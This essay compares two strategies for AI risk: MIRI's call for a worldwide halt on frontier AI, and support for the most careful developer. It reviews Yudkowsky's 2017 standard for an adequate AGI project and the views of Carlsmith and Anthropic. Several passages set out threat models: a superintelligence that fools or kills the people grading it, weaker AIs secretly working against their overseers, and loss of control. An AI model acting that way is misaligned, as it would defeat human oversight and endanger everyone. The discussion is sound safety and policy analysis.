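# If no AGI project is adequate: a global halt or support for the most careful developer

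## The 2017 standard for an adequate AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Alignment is the task of making such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend, or at least not cause a catastrophe. Some people who study alignment think that no organisation now building advanced AI is fit to build AGI, but they disagree about what to do. One camp wants governments to halt the work everywhere, while another would support the most careful developer and press the rest to improve. Both can trace their case to a list of what a project would need in order to build AGI safely, drawn up in 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

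### Why anyone grades developers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call an AI misaligned when it tends to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The likelihood of losing control depends partly on how long a developer's staff test a system, who can overrule them, and who can copy the code. Competition discourages care in all three. A developer that spends an extra year on safety may fall behind a rival, and if every developer reasons this way, they all take fewer precautions. Bengio and colleagues call this pattern a "race to the bottom".

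The companies or state projects building the most capable AI systems of their time are usually called frontier developers. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Grading companies is one way to push back against the race. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on the companies. Anthropic ranked highest with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, the weakest domain across the industry. Readers can learn from the grades which company is ahead, but much less about whether anyone should trust that company with AGI.

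*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) tries to define an adequate AGI project. Yudkowsky had been complaining that there was "no good guy group in AGI", no project that a well-meaning researcher could join, and an AI researcher asked him to list the qualities such a project would have. He wrote his answer in November 2017, and its remarks about particular companies describe them as he saw them then. MIRI published it on 30 May 2022, lightly edited and with repeated reminders that it was a 2017 document. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a rewrite they were happy with.

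The idea became public earlier, in a December 2017 fundraising post. In it, MIRI (2017) used the phrase "operationally adequate" for a project with these qualities and explained the project's purpose. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to think, and before that somebody would have to end the period of acute risk, in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a new technology, developed with the help of an early AGI that its makers confined to a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. MIRI called this "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned system with no more capability than the job required, and later had to correct readers who thought it meant minimally aligned AGI. The most likely builder of such a system was an operationally adequate project with a technological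 lead. MIRI believed no such project existed, though it saw ways one could come about.

The standard describes an organisation that would build AGI first and then use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. Some of Yudkowsky's requirements would look odd in an ordinary safety audit and make sense only given that goal.

### The six dimensions

The researcher had asked what would count as "minimal, adequate and good" performance on each quality. Yudkowsky answered with a scale of grades and used the lowest three for every quality.

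| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Power is out of the hands of people who reject the very idea of aligning AGI or want one in every household | A contract gives control of the code and ideas to a group that understands alignment, instead of to the board | The whole chain of command, board included, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
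| Research closure | Staff can get away with not publishing, at moderate personal cost | A closed group, with the leadership's blessing, withholds whatever might help others build AGI | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Encryption and non-disclosure agreements keep out amateurs | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without a nonroutine effort; all staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs offline in a guarded room |
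| Common good commitment | Leaders talk vaguely about democracy and sharing the gains | Leaders and staff openly favour being good to people, and would release a cancer cure if they had one and could do so | An explicit long-run commitment to humanity's considered wishes, and restraint in the short run |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders dimly see that an AI will not simply obey, and have hired people who at least appear to work on it | The safety team's output is neither obvious nor wrong; leaders expect some difficulty | A technical lead with proven ability to invent deep alignment measures has almost unlimited authority; everyone expects the work to be terribly hard |
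| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Roughly the level of Facebook's AI lab in 2017; can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the general field | A two-year lead over everyone, with no obvious way for rivals to catch up |

Command covers the running AGI as well as the code, so this dimension concerns who can give the system orders, both legally and in practice. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on an adequate board would object if the technical leaders kept a means of erasing the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public. He had in mind Elon Musk, who was then on OpenAI's board and had apparently wanted in 2015 to open-source superhumanly capable AI. If Musk could sway a majority of that board, OpenAI would not earn even the token grade. Musk left the board in February 2018.

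His case for closure rests on lead time, the period rivals would need to match the leading developer. Making a system safe competes with making it capable, so a careful project can succeed only if it is well ahead, and publishing gives away that lead. Two commenters on Yudkowsky's text objected in 2022. CronoDAS argued that secrecy breeds groupthink and reduces the number of people who can warn a project that it is about to do something stupid. Ofer pointed out that researchers can quit and take what they have learned to a competitor. Silos limit how much any one leaver knows, but the grades have a real gap for a scheme so concerned with leaks, because they include nothing about departing staff beyond non-disclosure agreements.

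Yudkowsky also described military-grade security, a level above adequate, but doubted that anyone should aim for it. An institution able to provide it would probably fall short on command and on commitment to the common good. The dimensions can therefore conflict, so a project cannot simply maximize each one.

He set the common good standard high because he expected the first AGI to be a limited system under constant supervision, unable to defend anyone against an unconstrained superintelligence (an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks). Its operators would therefore have to police every other use of AGI, and would end up with a veto over all of them. If they held the wrong values, the loss could be permanent. For the long run, he wanted them committed to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", his informal account of what humanity would want if it knew more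 and had thought longer. In the short run, he wanted them to put not harming humanity themselves ahead of doing everything they thought was a good idea.

Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer". The term builds on *security mindset*, from computer security. LessWrong's entry on that term quotes a passage by Bruce Schneier, in which he describes good security professionals as unable to enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. Yudkowsky wanted someone who looks at an AI design in that way and can also invent new protections that go well beyond patching the failures an ordinarily careful engineer would foresee.

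Even a well-funded project cannot reliably hire such a person. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote the same month, explains why with an argument from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. A chief executive without taste in design cannot tell a great designer from a man in a suit who imitates one. Similarly, leaders without the security mindset cannot tell who has it, and tend to hire somebody who talks soberly about risk. Adding an adviser does not solve the problem, because the adviser has to win an argument each time safety requires a sacrifice. Yudkowsky concluded that any newly funded project would lack the mindset by default. He thought that avoiding this essentially required trusting either himself or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, though he would not rule out a project under the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

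Alignment mindset is the weakest part of the standard as a public yardstick. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no clear instructions for improving a project's alignment mindset that didn't depend on particular people. If only a handful of people can recognise the quality, including Yudkowsky, who wrote the standard, outsiders have no good way to check a verdict of "inadequate" on the dimension that matters most. The verdict may still be right, and Bensinger repeated it in 2022, writing that no existing project was anywhere near adequacy on all the dimensions.

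### The sharp line and the year of danger

Yudkowsky gave the intermediate grades to oblige his questioner. He said he tends to divide things sharply into "adequate" and "not adequate", and that "improving" meant inadequate. When a project with adequate closure joins one whose closure is only improving, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, and the combined project takes the lower grade. For example, if a project that screens its staff deeply joins one that relies on non-disclosure agreements, the combined project includes unscreened people. He thought similar remarks applied to the other dimensions, so a strong project cannot raise a weak one's grade by absorbing it.

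The standard is strict about secrecy and security because, in the scenario Yudkowsky thought most likely, the leading project has for at least a year an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough even for the one minimal task of preventing others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, favour capability over transparency, run the system at full power and destroy the world at once. A leak to the wider world would be fatal. A leak to several intelligence services would very probably be fatal too, because at least one government would fail to work through the alignment problem from scratch and each would fear the others. Even a leak of the main ideas could let a rival build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

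If that forecast holds, partial security does little good, because a single theft during the year would defeat the whole effort. He stated it as his own expectation, though, and did not argue for it at length. In a later passage, which Bensinger quoted in the 2022 comments, he describes a best case in which only a very few actors have AGI for between three months and two years. The demands for closure and security depend on such an interval existing. Someone who doesn't expect a stage when a stolen copy could end the world has less reason to consider a half-secure project as bad as an open one.

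### The success curve

Yudkowsky's "logistic success curve" offers a more general argument for the sharp line. He assumed that as a project becomes more careful, its chance of avoiding catastrophe barely rises at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. He introduced the curve in the security dialogue, where an investor asks an expert to help a company whose trading drones have no serious protection against fraud. The investor hopes that good advice might raise the chance of success from nothing to 10%. The expert replies that improvements multiply the odds, so a fivefold gain would still leave a hopeless project with almost no chance, but a project that already has a 15% chance may be well worth helping.

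Whether modest improvements are worth the effort therefore depends on where a project sits on the curve. In 2017 Yudkowsky put the leading projects at the bottom. He did not think either DeepMind or OpenAI was "out of the basement" on alignment mindset, and he judged OpenAI to be further behind on several dimensions, although its safety research was significantly better. These placements are one expert's judgement, for which he offered no measurements, and the shape of the curve is an analogy from computer security.

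### What Yudkowsky recommended

He nevertheless described ways forward. He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for an adequate lead in resources. If it closed its research within a silo, added adequate security, somehow acquired alignment mindset inside the silo and put the silo under trustworthy command, he guessed that "it might be possible to save the Earth" and that the world would begin to leave the floor of the curve. He suggested that someone with a great deal of money could take as many OpenAI researchers as could pass screening, found a separate organisation with them and recruit from there. He advised looking for talent among brilliant young computer security researchers as well as machine learning researchers.

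His highest grade for resources, labelled "unrealistic", was a single global project to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. It would have far more computing power and talent than anyone else, something would keep rivals from arising, and it could take ten extra years or more to get alignment right. He imagined that wiser civilisations would do it this way. He wrote that nobody on Earth could create such a project with adequate command, mindset and commitment to the common good, and that nobody should try, because the attempt would only create a more dangerous competitor. If that competitor did align its AGI, he wrote, the people likely to be in charge might use it to produce suffering on an enormous scale. His options did not include an agreement that nobody should build AGI.

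An adequate project also needed a lead, because without one it would have to finish after its less cautious rivals or stop being careful. Yudkowsky's opening summary puts this lead at a year or more, and his adequate grade on resources requires two years. The expert in MIRI's dialogue says that building a secure version of a novel system takes longer than building a careless one by at least two years or 50%, whichever is less. She calls this a very optimistic minimum.

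This requirement implies that care does no good unless a careful developer is in the lead, so people who would back the most careful developer can cite it. MIRI, which now calls for a global halt, can cite the same text's verdict that no project qualifies. Each side also has to set part of the 2017 text aside, because Yudkowsky gave no credit for being the best of an inadequate field, and he proposed better projects as the remedy without suggesting that everyone stop.

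## The argument from universal inadequacy to a global halt

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to AGI development. His opinion of the developers had not improved since 2017, and he had lost hope that anyone would work out how to align AGI before somebody built it. MIRI soon adopted the same goal and has campaigned for it ever since.

### From better projects to no projects

In a September 2021 online chat, an invited guest asked Yudkowsky whether his gloom came from technical problems or a failure to coordinate. He answered that it came from technical problems. Even if a handful of projects worked together, he said, or a handful of governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over AGI, somebody else would build it three months or two years later and kill everyone. He saw "no obvious winnable position into which to play the board". He expected DeepMind to build AGI first. If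 Anthropic came second, it might hold back too, but within a couple more years the technology would reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that stole the code from each other.

A guest objected that this was a coordination problem after all, because humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky had not counted that as an option. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but thought Earth would never do the same. When someone suggested making the public afraid of AGI research, he asked what a delay would achieve if everyone died at the end. He also worried that officials would use the fear to argue for building their own AGI first.

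He later added a preface that is in some tension with MIRI's present position. He wrote that anyone who would rather coordinate than destroy the world shouldn't rule out joining whoever was in the lead, provided that person seemed to feel the same way. He advised them not to be too picky, saying that a world that ended a year later was still better than one that ended at once.

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME on 29 March that the pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. AI research had taken more than sixty years to get this far, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half that long. He added that researchers would have to succeed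 at the first critical attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of those chips, member states should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Two days later he added that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first, as some readers had claimed. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy, but that it was what remained after he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

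MIRI became slightly more hopeful during 2023. Its staff had less faith than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most-read page for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One staff member publicly disagreed and expected that influencing decision-makers inside the labs would have more impact, at least over the next one to three years.

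In its 2024 communications strategy, under the heading "Shut it Down", MIRI stated its new objective of convincing the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) said the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but conceded that the political will did not yet exist.

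### Building it together or not building it

In 2017, Yudkowsky told people not to attempt a single global AGI project. A worldwide ban is a different proposal, because under a ban nobody builds AGI.

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a global project with a global halt. They argue that the project would need a ban everywhere else anyway, because otherwise its researchers would run out of time. They would not exempt even one institute from the ban, because they think nobody has the technical ability to do the job, just as an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist can.

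Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the institute's managers could keep refusing proposals. Engineers at Chernobyl had failed to complete their safety test three times before the attempt that destroyed the reactor, and NASA had postponed the space shuttle Challenger's last flight three times. The head of a global AI institute might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades while researchers promised a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less sure of this point because they have studied machine intelligence, not bureaucracies.

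The same worry applies to the officials who would run a ban. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would let an international technical body approve some training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Hopeful researchers would lobby that body too, although its staff would have no AGI of their own to launch.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI have not set out their case as a formal proof, but one can assemble it from what they have written:

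1. One failed project anywhere is enough to kill everyone. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a call for a demonstration in Washington, the book's campaigners apply this to any company or group on the planet that builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.
2. No project is adequate. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.
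3. None can become adequate in the time available. Yudkowsky thinks the work could take thirty years or more. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and that it could not rule out a year or two.
4. Improvement short of adequacy barely helps. Projects are on the floor of the success curve, so given how little anyone knows, it doesn't matter who is in charge.
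5. One developer stopping does not stop the rest. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, another company or country would destroy the world instead.
6. A halt is hard to achieve, but more attainable than adequacy. MIRI calls persuading governments "the most viable path".

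They conclude that people who want humanity to survive should work for a worldwide halt.

To support the claim about a single failure, MIRI first argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level. In Go, AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one within about a year, and a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that humans would be unable to stop it.

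In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the goals to be wrong. Developers correct an AI by training it on behaviour that people can judge, which is safe only while the system is too weak to fool them. He expected such corrections to fail when the system became much more capable. He compared this to teaching a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. A far more intelligent version would work out from the rest of arithmetic that this was false, and might similarly get around a lesson against manipulating people. By then, a bad output could deceive or kill the people grading it before they could correct the system. A guest replied that designers would probably notice such faults earlier, in weaker systems. Much of the case for careful developers depends on whether the guest was right, because testing weak systems helps only if it reveals something about how strong ones will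 behave.

The book's campaigners say that everyone will die, while MIRI calls extinction "the expected outcome" in *The Problem* and catastrophe "the most likely outcome" in its *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty. Other people who take the danger seriously often give lower odds. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10%, though he has also called the existential threat more than 50% likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10–25%.

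A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 strategy estimated the chance of extinction this century at less than 20% and complained that MIRI makes few predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Another reader defended MIRI, saying that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without forecasting the weather two months ahead. But a third noted that those scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070. The criticism of MIRI seems fair, and it matters to the choice between a halt and support for a careful developer. If Amodei's estimate is right, the leading projects are already well above the bottom of the success curve. A halt might still be justified at those odds, but extra care by a developer could also save a great many lives in expectation.

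### A verdict on methods as well as organisations

The meaning of "inadequate" has changed since 2017. Yudkowsky's original standard mostly concerned the organisation. He and Soares now argue first that no one could build a safe superintelligence with modern methods. They keep the organisational criticism as a second argument, saying that even if today's technology were sufficient, companies as careless as the present ones would almost certainly fail.

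If the methods cannot work, it hardly matters how carefully a company applies them. This technical claim is therefore MIRI's best reason to think that partial improvement barely helps, and it also makes the success curve less important. The comparison with alchemy, however, is too pessimistic by Yudkowsky's own account. No chemical procedure turns lead into gold, but he wrote in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, that alignment is not impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. If better methods exist, a developer that works harder to find them, and stops when the current ones start to fail, should have better odds than one that does neither. Yudkowsky can reply that a careful developer won't find them in the few years it has, but his case then depends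 on timing as well as on the quality of today's methods.

### What universal inadequacy leaves open

Someone can agree that every developer is inadequate and still reject a halt. They might try to found a better project, as Yudkowsky recommended in 2017. They might support the most careful existing developer or persuade one company to quit. The argument's other premises are meant to rule out these alternatives. If a failed AGI project killed only some people, the world could learn from it, much as airlines learn from crashes. If a project could become adequate in time, the 2017 plan would still make sense. And if other companies followed when one stopped, campaigners could concentrate on the leader.

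Supporters of the most careful developer can accept much of this. Their disagreement with MIRI is mainly about whether partial improvement helps and how likely a halt is. One can write the comparison as a simple inequality. Suppose that a certain amount of effort raises the probability of a lasting halt by *h*, and that such a halt would raise humanity's chance of survival by *g*. Suppose that the same effort, spent on making the leading developer more careful, would raise the chance of survival by *c*. Working for a halt is then the better use of effort if

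*h* × *g* > *c*.

The fact that no project is adequate does not determine any of these quantities. Given MIRI's view of partial improvement, *c* is almost zero, so even a small *h* is enough to favor campaigning for a halt. MIRI can therefore consistently hold that policy work is very unlikely to succeed and is still the best plan available. Anyone who thinks that care makes a real difference needs much better evidence that campaigning can bring about a halt.

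So far MIRI's evidence for *h* mostly concerns what governments would do if they agreed with it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood the threat would want to join a treaty out of fear for their own lives. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. If the United States, China, Russia and several other powers all believed their survival was at stake, a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't dare defy them. This is plausible, but those leaders would first have to be convinced that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. That is the hardest step, because many experts who are worried about AI don't believe it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

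The inequality also omits the downsides of a halt. Enforcement could mean sanctions that impoverish people, or even war, and everyone would wait longer for whatever benefits more advanced AI could bring. In his notes to the TIME article, Yudkowsky accepted that a critic could reasonably argue that the treaty was not worth the force it would require. He said he had described the force plainly to help honest critics make that argument. MIRI's case therefore also depends on the premise that the danger is great enough to justify these downsides. That premise is easy to accept if extinction is nearly certain, but if the probability is 10%, people could reasonably disagree about how much force would be justified.

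### Why MIRI rejects compromise

Legislators usually win a majority by compromising. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI predicted that compromise would weaken most laws meant to prevent human extinction until they no longer worked. It thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws if, and only if, they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI doubts that partial measures add much safety, whether legislators or developers adopt them.

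MIRI therefore decided to be blunt. Many other organisations were already seeking compromises, and MIRI believed that many of their staff privately agreed with it but watered down the message in public. It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate such drastic action. MIRI accepted that some policymakers might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings in the short term.

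MIRI has not rejected every small step. Yudkowsky called the proposed six-month pause an improvement "on the margin", and in its 2026 summary MIRI said it did not expect states to adopt its treaty immediately. It suggested that the United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and tracking the AI chips in their own territory. MIRI objects to legislation that treats such measures as enough.

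Arms control history gives some reason to doubt that leaders must accept the whole argument before they act. MIRI cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as one precedent for its own treaty. The 1974 treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests but did not end them, and governments that disagreed about a great deal still agreed on that limit. MIRI could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a smaller nuclear test, leaves no time for a second agreement.

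### The off-switch

While it tries to persuade governments to agree to a halt, MIRI asks them and the labs for a less drastic step, an "off-switch": international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI development, and working procedures for using them. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca). It would give governments the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop frontier AI from advancing, even though they lacked the political will to do so at the time.

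People who don't share MIRI's estimate of the danger can also support preparing for a halt. A government that thinks a halt would be premature may still want the ability to impose one after a serious accident. MIRI expects that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a near miss or a surge in public support, and preparing early would let governments act while it lasted.

But an off-switch is useful only if somebody uses it in time. In the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject a wait-and-see approach because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. By their reasoning, a government that builds the off-switch and waits for a clear warning may wait too long. They also want to ban some research, since further breakthroughs might let people build superintelligence with so little hardware that no government could prevent it. An off-switch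 that controls large clusters of chips would become less effective as those breakthroughs accumulated.

### Building superintelligence later

MIRI said in its 2024 strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and waste a great deal of potential, but that people should build them only once they know how to do so safely. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban could leave existing AI such as chatbots and self-driving cars in place, and that most people would hardly notice the difference.

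They don't think a monitoring regime could last forever, but suggest that eighty years, roughly the time since the invention of the atomic bomb, might well be enough. They recommend using that time to make adult humans more intelligent, so that more capable people can work on alignment. Soares had earlier proposed human enhancement partly because regulators would find it hard to tell when AI had become safe to develop further, whereas successful enhancement would be easier to recognise.

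This is MIRI's answer to Yudkowsky's 2021 question about what a delay would be for. It is also the least developed part of the case, because it replaces one unsolved scientific problem with another. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people need not agree on enhancement to agree on a halt. They are right, because a government could spend the time on ordinary alignment research instead. But *g* in the inequality is large only if somebody uses the time well, and a halt that collapsed after ten years with little progress would mostly postpone the danger.

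### The reply to "support the least bad company"

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some AI companies are more careful than others, but argue that even the more careful ones are reckless. They think Anthropic looks responsible mainly because observers judge it against other AI companies. They accuse it of changing its voluntary safety commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them. They also criticise Amodei for comparing AI to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress while believing that AI has a 10–25% chance of causing a catastrophe for civilisation. They write that in a normal industry, nobody would praise a company's restraint while it chose to endanger billions of lives.

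This criticism shows that the most careful company may deserve little praise, but not that supporting it would be useless. A patient who must choose between two bad surgeons still has reason to prefer the better one. To rebut this, Yudkowsky and Soares need their technical claim that no company, however careful, can build AGI safely, just as neither surgeon could perform an impossible operation.

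Advocates of a halt have another argument, which applies even if the careful company builds AGI first and keeps it under control. Its rivals would still be working, and Yudkowsky expected the next project to succeed within three months to two years. The careful company would therefore have to align an AGI powerful enough to stop everyone else, which is harder and more dangerous than building a well-behaved product. The 2017 plan relied on that step, and by 2021 Yudkowsky thought it was too difficult to complete in the time available. This seems to me the strongest reply, because it means that a company's safety record is not enough to show that supporting it makes the world safer.

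No one can count on careless rivals to fail on their own, either. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people. Both remain among the largest companies in their industries. In July 2025, xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense around the time its chatbot, Grok, was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

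When pressed, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a government must consult the head of an AI lab, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the least bad option, because he has kept his word in their dealings with him. They have low confidence in this view and note that other people were frightened enough of Hassabis to start rival companies. The Future of Life Institute's graders, by contrast, ranked Anthropic first in 2026. People who want to support the most careful developer therefore have to decide which one that is, and careful observers disagree about the answer.

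Yudkowsky and Soares advise governments not to give any lab head a veto, since a plan to prevent extinction cannot depend on the consent of the companies it would restrain. They also say that any company that believes it must race because others already are should be begging world leaders to stop everyone, including itself.

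## The case for backing the most careful developer

Some people accept most of what MIRI says about the danger and have gone to work for an AI company anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to do so in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he eventually led a team that studied how much was at stake in advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the document that describes how the company wants its AI, Claude, to behave.

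### An inadequate company that may still do good

Carlsmith thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He concedes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, humanity's extinction or total disempowerment, and says everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

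Carlsmith also writes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning one that would reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment to a level that a prudent and coordinated civilisation would accept. Yudkowsky reached the same verdict, though his 2017 standard mostly concerned the organisation rather than the plan. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he knew of, and the work made him more pessimistic. The plan is either to get lucky, and find that people can control superintelligent systems without first making rapid scientific advances, or to rely on weaker AIs to make those advances. Those AIs might be working against the people relying on them, and nobody can learn from a fatal mistake by trying again.

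Carlsmith does not think medical and economic benefits justify this risk at present. In his view, the only viable reason to try to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway.

He still thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation. Frontier companies are well placed to do certain useful things, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks Anthropic also does harm by intensifying the race, bringing dangerous AI closer and taking part in risky development, but that the good currently seems to outweigh this harm. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure of his verdict than he would like to be.

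Carlsmith asks what would change if Anthropic disappeared while its rivals carried on. He can ask this even if he grants that Anthropic falls far short of adequate. Yudkowsky's 2017 grades don't measure that difference. But as Carlsmith points out, the comparison is easy to get wrong because Anthropic's staff would not disappear with the company. Some of them might be making a competitor safer or advising a government.

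Carlsmith also separates a company's effect from that of one employee. Somebody who joins an organisation usually strengthens whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. Safety researchers may be an exception. Carlsmith knows people at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic whose work he considers useful and ethical. One could therefore agree that he should join Anthropic without agreeing that investors, customers or governments should help it stay ahead. The case for backing the whole company requires the stronger claim that its overall effect is good.

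### Anthropic's founding rationale

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that safety research needs frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well each method works as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce compelling evidence of it.

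A company that builds frontier models to study their dangers may also bring those dangers about sooner. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off, because safety research done with too little caution could speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying only systems far behind the frontier. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. By the time of the release, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

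Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment is, and considered three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. The company expected safety research to make the most difference here. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of this and warn governments and other institutions so that they could prevent such a system from being built. In a slightly less pessimistic case, the world might need to halt AI progress while research continued.

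Anthropic's founding document includes a conditional case for MIRI's policy of a halt. MIRI thinks people already know enough to call for one, whereas Anthropic proposed to find out which scenario it was in. But Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. This weakens its proposal, because a company might learn which scenario it is in only after building such a system, when it may be too late.

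Anthropic also hopes to change how its competitors behave. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a "race to the top" in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. If customers and job applicants preferred safe developers, careless companies would lose business and recruits, which would reverse the race to the bottom. In 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped that announcing its safety policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones.

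Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls the company's position a "calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anyone who thinks governments could stop all developers need not accept the bet, and this reason for building AI weakens as a halt becomes more attainable.

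### How a careful developer is meant to lower the risk

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025, described the benefits in more detail that July in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, on the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. He said that listeners should take his incentives into account and that he was speaking only for himself.

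Karnofsky is most excited about inventing precautions that are practical for rivals to copy. People in the field call the burden of such precautions a "safety tax". A developer might start with an idea that seems likely to reduce risk, try it on its own systems, and find many ways in which it fails or is more burdensome than expected. After the developer fixes these problems, competitors can adopt the measure without falling behind. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, where heavy early spending on research produced an energy source that could compete on its merits. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic system that makes it much harder for users to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another is limiting how much data can leave the company's network, which would make it harder to steal a model.

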